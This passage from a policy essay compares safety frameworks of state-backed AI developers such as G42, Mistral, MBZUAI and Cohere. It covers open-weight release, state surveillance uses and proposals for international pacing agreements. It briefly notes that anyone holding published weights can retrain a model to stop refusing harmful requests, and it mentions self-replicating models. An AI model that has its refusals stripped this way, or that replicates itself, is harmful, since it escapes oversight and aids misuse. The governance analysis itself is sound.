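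The score also depends on promises, because the reviewers checked only whether each framework described a process. They did not assess whether the process was good or whether the company followed it, and they warn that a company can score well with detailed commitments it doesn't keep. G42's score is low by their standards, even though it ranks third. A company that copied the best provision from each of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, more than twice G42's score.

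State backing alone doesn't seem to produce good frameworks. Cohere, in which Canada is buying shares, scored lowest of the 12. It dismissed some dangers, such as models that replicate themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. Naver, which competed in South Korea's state contest until January 2026, scored second lowest.

The leaders are also an imperfect standard. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. G42's pause rule, as METR quotes it, has no such exception, so as written it is now stricter than some of the leaders' rules. But G42 is well behind the frontier, so a promise to pause restricts it very little. The leaders weakened their promises as their models approached the thresholds, and G42 might do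 the same.

### Whether followers need the leaders' safeguards

A small developer could reasonably object to this comparison. Thorough tests for biological and cyber dangers need specialists that even large companies struggle to hire, and protecting weights against foreign spies is extremely expensive. If a model can only do what older, widely available models already can, the tests will probably find no new dangers, and a thief would gain little by stealing it.

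METR has written a sample policy for developers in this position, which allows lighter measures if a developer meets three conditions. Its models must be less capable overall than the frontier models of a fixed date, such as early 2024. Its models must also do substantially worse than those frontier models and human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities. Finally, the developer must not have trained its models specially on chemical or biological data.

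The fixed date is important because a developer that promises only to stay a year behind the leaders can release more dangerous models every year without breaking its promise. Under METR's conditions, a developer has to adopt full safeguards once its models pass a certain level, even if the leaders are still far ahead. With early 2024 as the date, ALLaM could probably keep the lighter measures, but K2 Horizon and Mistral Large 4 almost certainly could not.

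Mistral is roughly six months to a year behind the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write programs to exploit them. If the same lag applied to hacking, Mistral would reach that level between October 2026 and April 2027. Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, so Mistral may need longer, but a lag of a year or two doesn't justify going without a safety framework.

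The strongest argument for leniency is that Mistral and the Gulf developers are rarely the first to reach a new capability. If a Chinese developer has already published weights with the same dangerous ability, one more model adds little risk, because an attacker can download the existing one. This is a good argument about a single release, but it fails if every developer uses it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticize the leading developers for the same reasoning, because if each developer relaxes its rules whenever a competitor does, the rules can only get weaker.

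It also ignores differences between models that score about the same overall. One may be better at biology because of its training data, work better in Arabic, or be cheaper to run on ordinary hardware. A developer can find such differences only by testing its own model.

Mistral, TII and MBZUAI publish their models' weights, so unlike the leading developers, they have no need to protect those weights from theft after release. Publishing the weights also makes safeguards against misuse much easier to remove. METR notes that such safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

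Publishing a model's weights makes the decision whether to release it more important. OpenAI can respond to a newly discovered danger by blocking users or changing its model, but MBZUAI can't change copies of K2 Horizon on other people's computers. An open-weight developer could do without much of Anthropic's security program, but it needs good tests and a firm rule about when to keep a model private. G42 comes closest to such a rule. It treats open release as an option for models at its lowest security level, which would rule out publishing a model that had reached one of its danger thresholds.

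## Whether a larger state-backed share would make AI safer

A government can be more patient with a dangerous model than a company whose investors want revenue. In September 2026, however, French and German officials argued against a slowdown. A private investment bust would probably make AI somewhat safer for a few years by slowing the leading developers, but that effect wouldn't depend on who owned the chips. Whether state backing itself helps depends on how close the state-backed programs get to the frontier and on who can overrule their owners.

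### Why state money might be more patient

Private developers have to earn back what investors gave them, so a delay for safety tests can lose them customers and perhaps their next funding round. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace but agrees about the cause. He calls the contest for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst outcomes.

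Neither proposes that governments own the developers. Still, a program funded by a ministry would escape some of this pressure. Humain would escape less of it because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Private companies also sometimes hold back a model. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026).

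The most systematic comparison is in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which ranks three ways to organize a project to build advanced AI. In the table, 1 is best.

| Property | Private company | One government | United States and allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
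| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgments about large Western projects, above all an American one, but the reasoning is still useful. A government does well on security because it can vet staff and guard buildings to military standards, though that does little for Mistral or MBZUAI while they publish their weights. It does badly on preventing a race and keeping the peace because other states may fear what it will do with the model and hurry to build their own, which could make them less careful even if the first government is careful with its model.

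The argument that public law makes state-backed AI safer is stronger in Europe than in the Gulf. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei wants, such as outside evaluators, has been in EU law since August 2025. But that law would apply to Mistral even if it had no public shareholders.

State money brings public audits. The European Court of Auditors, for example, checks the accounts of EuroHPC JU every year, but it checks how the money was spent, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Governments could make safety tests a condition of their money, but the conditions Canada announced for its investment in Cohere concern the company's headquarters, jobs and infrastructure.

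Governments can also bind their own programs by treaty. If Saudi Arabia agreed to limit training runs, it could tell Humain to comply, whereas Washington might need a new law to restrain OpenAI. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, similarly requires members to apply its rules to public authorities but gives them more choice about how to deal with private companies. But it leaves out national defense and lets members exempt national security, so it would miss some of the most dangerous uses.

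The last argument is that a bust would slow the development of frontier models and give safety research time to catch up. More time would help. Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But a developer that is short of money may cut safety research too. If development and safety research both slow to half speed, safety researchers will be no better prepared when the next dangerous model arrives.

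Governments could prevent this without training any models. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defense and the protection of public services. In a bust, more such spending would do more for safety than another state-backed developer would.

### Reasons to hurry without investors

European officials were unenthusiastic when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw it as an attempt by the leaders to stay in first place (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, called the debate "irrelevant" for European companies, which first had to catch up.

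Mistral has no plans to slow down either. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the American safety debate had been a cover for some competitors' negligence. A month later he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

Mistral has a commercial interest in saying this, but Germany's digital ministry doesn't sell models. The ministry's answer suggests that wanting independence can make a government hurry even without pressure from investors. Kristian Kersting, a German professor of AI, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would end up writing their own rules. The Europeans may be right about the leaders' motives, but the leaders' warnings could still be correct.

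Saudi Arabia's crown prince launched Humain, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. An engineer who wants to delay a release at either company might have to disappoint a senior official who has much more power than a venture capitalist.

In the Chatham House paper on defense and AI, Bego describes how the state and a developer can push each other into mistakes. A government that needs a national champion for its security and prestige is reluctant to regulate or embarrass the company, which is reluctant to refuse the government's requests because it needs the contracts. Their growing dependence on each other could pressure both toward "removing safeguards and rushing potentially harmful deployment".

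A bust would make AI developers more dependent on government revenue. Suppose a developer earns €800 million a year from private customers and €200 million from its government. If private sales halve, the government's share of revenue rises from a fifth to a third without any new contract. The company would then find it harder to tell the defense ministry that a model isn't ready.

There are early signs of the pressure Bego describes. The EU has delayed and weakened parts of its AI Act after member states worried about holding back European champions. In the United States, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 during a dispute over how the military could use its models. Anthropic could survive the label because it had plenty of other customers.

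More developers would also compete for the few people who can test a model for biological or cyber dangers, and more countries would have to accept any limit on AI. If a limit needs three governments and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, there is a 73% chance that all three agree, and with ten governments the chance falls to 35%. Chatham House finds that governments disagree radically about how strategically important AI is, and that the institutions meant to bring them together cannot enforce a deal.

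### What states have done with these tools

Belfield worries that a government could turn its own AI against its citizens. The record in the Gulf and the EU gives some reason for this worry, but checks on such abuse have worked very differently in the two places.

In December 2019 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the UAE's government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track its users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press found that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind the app. One of ToTok's creators denied that it was a spying tool. ToTok was not an AI model, but a modern language model would make it far cheaper to read everything such an app collects.

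Much of the visible resistance came from abroad. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking services they provided to the UAE government through an Emirati company.

Saudi Arabia's data agency, which created ALLaM, also runs Baseer, a system that analyzes camera footage to manage crowds of pilgrims in Mecca. This can save lives, because crushes there have killed many people. But the agency is in charge of enforcing the kingdom's data protection law, so it would have to police itself if it began using the cameras to track dissidents.

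European governments have misused such tools too. The Dutch government combined data from many agencies in a system called SyRI, which flagged people as likely welfare cheats. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Parliament passed the law even though new EU limits on police use of facial recognition had taken effect the month before.

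Military use of AI is harder to police in either region. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems for military or national security use, and France's armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models. A government doesn't need its own developer to use AI this way. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, launched in December 2025, gives the department's three million staff access to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and at first included Anthropic's as well. But a private supplier can refuse some requests, which Humain could hardly do because the Saudi state owns it.

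### If the programs win customers but stay behind

Suppose that after a bust, Mistral and MBZUAI's K2 Horizon supply ministries, banks and hospitals across Europe and the Gulf but remain a year behind the best models. The arguments about racing then become much weaker, because a developer that far behind gives the leaders little reason to hurry. Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should choose this position, aiming for the most useful AI and leaving the race to build the most powerful models to others.

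The models that customers had used before matter more in this case. Mistral did worse than most of its rivals on safety benchmarks in 2026, so a company that switched from Claude to Mistral might get a model that helps more readily with harmful requests. Bego adds that moving from a long-established supplier to a newer one also creates security risks until the new products mature.

A program with weaker models might also try to win customers by imposing fewer restrictions. Bego thinks some countries could promote their models' lack of guardrails as a selling point, much as a few countries now dominate the spyware trade. The paper's example is Russia, and there is no sign that Mistral or MBZUAI markets its models this way. But a bust would leave many developers desperate for buyers, and those buyers could include governments that want to monitor their critics.

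Relying on older models can also be dangerous for the customer, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense. It recommends combining several protections, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, and keeping open-weight models in reserve. A state-backed model a year behind the frontier would be a reasonable part of that reserve if its developer published the weights.

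If MBZUAI or Mistral publishes a model's weights, a police ministry anywhere could use the model on people's private messages without the developer knowing. The added risk is modest while equally good Chinese models are available, but it will grow as the published models improve, even if they stay a year behind the leading ones.

### If a state-backed program reaches the frontier

A state-backed program could reach the frontier only if the leading developers stopped advancing for long enough, which is unlikely. If one did, the answer to whether a larger state-backed share would make AI safer would change. A frontier model may have dangerous abilities that no other developer has encountered, so its owner would have to decide what to do without anyone else's experience to draw on.

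A frontier developer in the EU would give European regulators some new power over safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a country without a frontier developer can't regulate a model during development and can only set conditions for selling or using the finished product. If a leading lab were based in Paris, European regulators could inspect its training runs.

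They might also lose the will to use that power. Bego expects governments to regulate less once they can shape the market by building their own products. The Commission could order Mistral to withdraw a model, but it would be acting against a company that several member states own shares in and that some might regard as essential to their defense. The EU's advantage is that the decision would involve a regulator, courts and a press that the French government doesn't control.

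In Abu Dhabi, the same man chairs G42 and advises on national security, so the official with the most reason to use a powerful model would also head the company deciding whether it was safe. G42 has a pause rule, but the people who apply it work for G42. The main outside check would be the US government, which could add safety tests to its conditions for supplying chips.

State backing could still help in one respect, by protecting leading models from theft. Belfield is probably right that a government can do this better than a company can. Publishing the weights would remove that advantage, so a program that publishes its models today would have to stop publishing them before it reached the frontier, just when doing so would bring it the most prestige.

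### Pacing agreements and the Manchester Compact

Two proposals from November 2026 show how these programs might fit into an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let governments block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

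Such waits would give followers a good reason to stay out. If each wait delayed the leaders by its full length, and Mistral kept improving at its usual pace, Mistral would close a gap of six months to a year after two to six waits. The leaders would expect this and might refuse to wait unless the followers agreed to join once they caught up.

A bust would make the two groups' interests diverge further. A leader that can't pay for its next training run loses little by promising to delay it. A state-backed program with money left would give up much more, because those months would be its best chance to catch up. An agreement would therefore probably be easier to reach before a bust than if governments began negotiating during one.

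Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the other proposal on November 30. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. They appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
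- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

State-backed programs could meet the second and third guardrails if their owners wanted to. Chatham House (2026) notes that private companies hold most of the information about what AI can do and how it fails. A government that owned a developer would have such information, but might be even less willing than a private company to share it with rivals. Britain is offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which would be useful to programs that can't hire enough testers.

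The first and last guardrails conflict with open-weight release, because nobody can step in or keep bad actors away once a powerful model is free to download. France could reasonably ask to exempt models below a fixed level of danger, which would reduce safety only a little. The last guardrail also relies on governments to prevent misuse, so it would do nothing about ToTok or SyRI unless the compact covered governments' own use of AI.

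Membership is another problem. The G20 includes Saudi Arabia, France, Germany, the EU, South Korea, Japan, India and Canada, but not the UAE, which has the Gulf's best model and most of its chips. Britain could invite the UAE as a guest, as earlier hosts have done, but a guest has less reason to feel bound by the result.

The compact wouldn't be a treaty, at least at first, and the G20 has no inspectors. Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Belfield suggests enforcing a stronger deal by barring countries that refuse inspections from importing large numbers of advanced chips. Future chips could even require approval from several governments before starting a very large training run.

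Chip controls of this kind would work quickly on Saudi Arabia, which already needs licenses. They would work on Europe only if Washington brought back restrictions it had just abolished, and they wouldn't restrain the United States. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Saudi Arabia and France are unlikely to accept limits on programs that are still catching up if the two leading countries refuse limits themselves.
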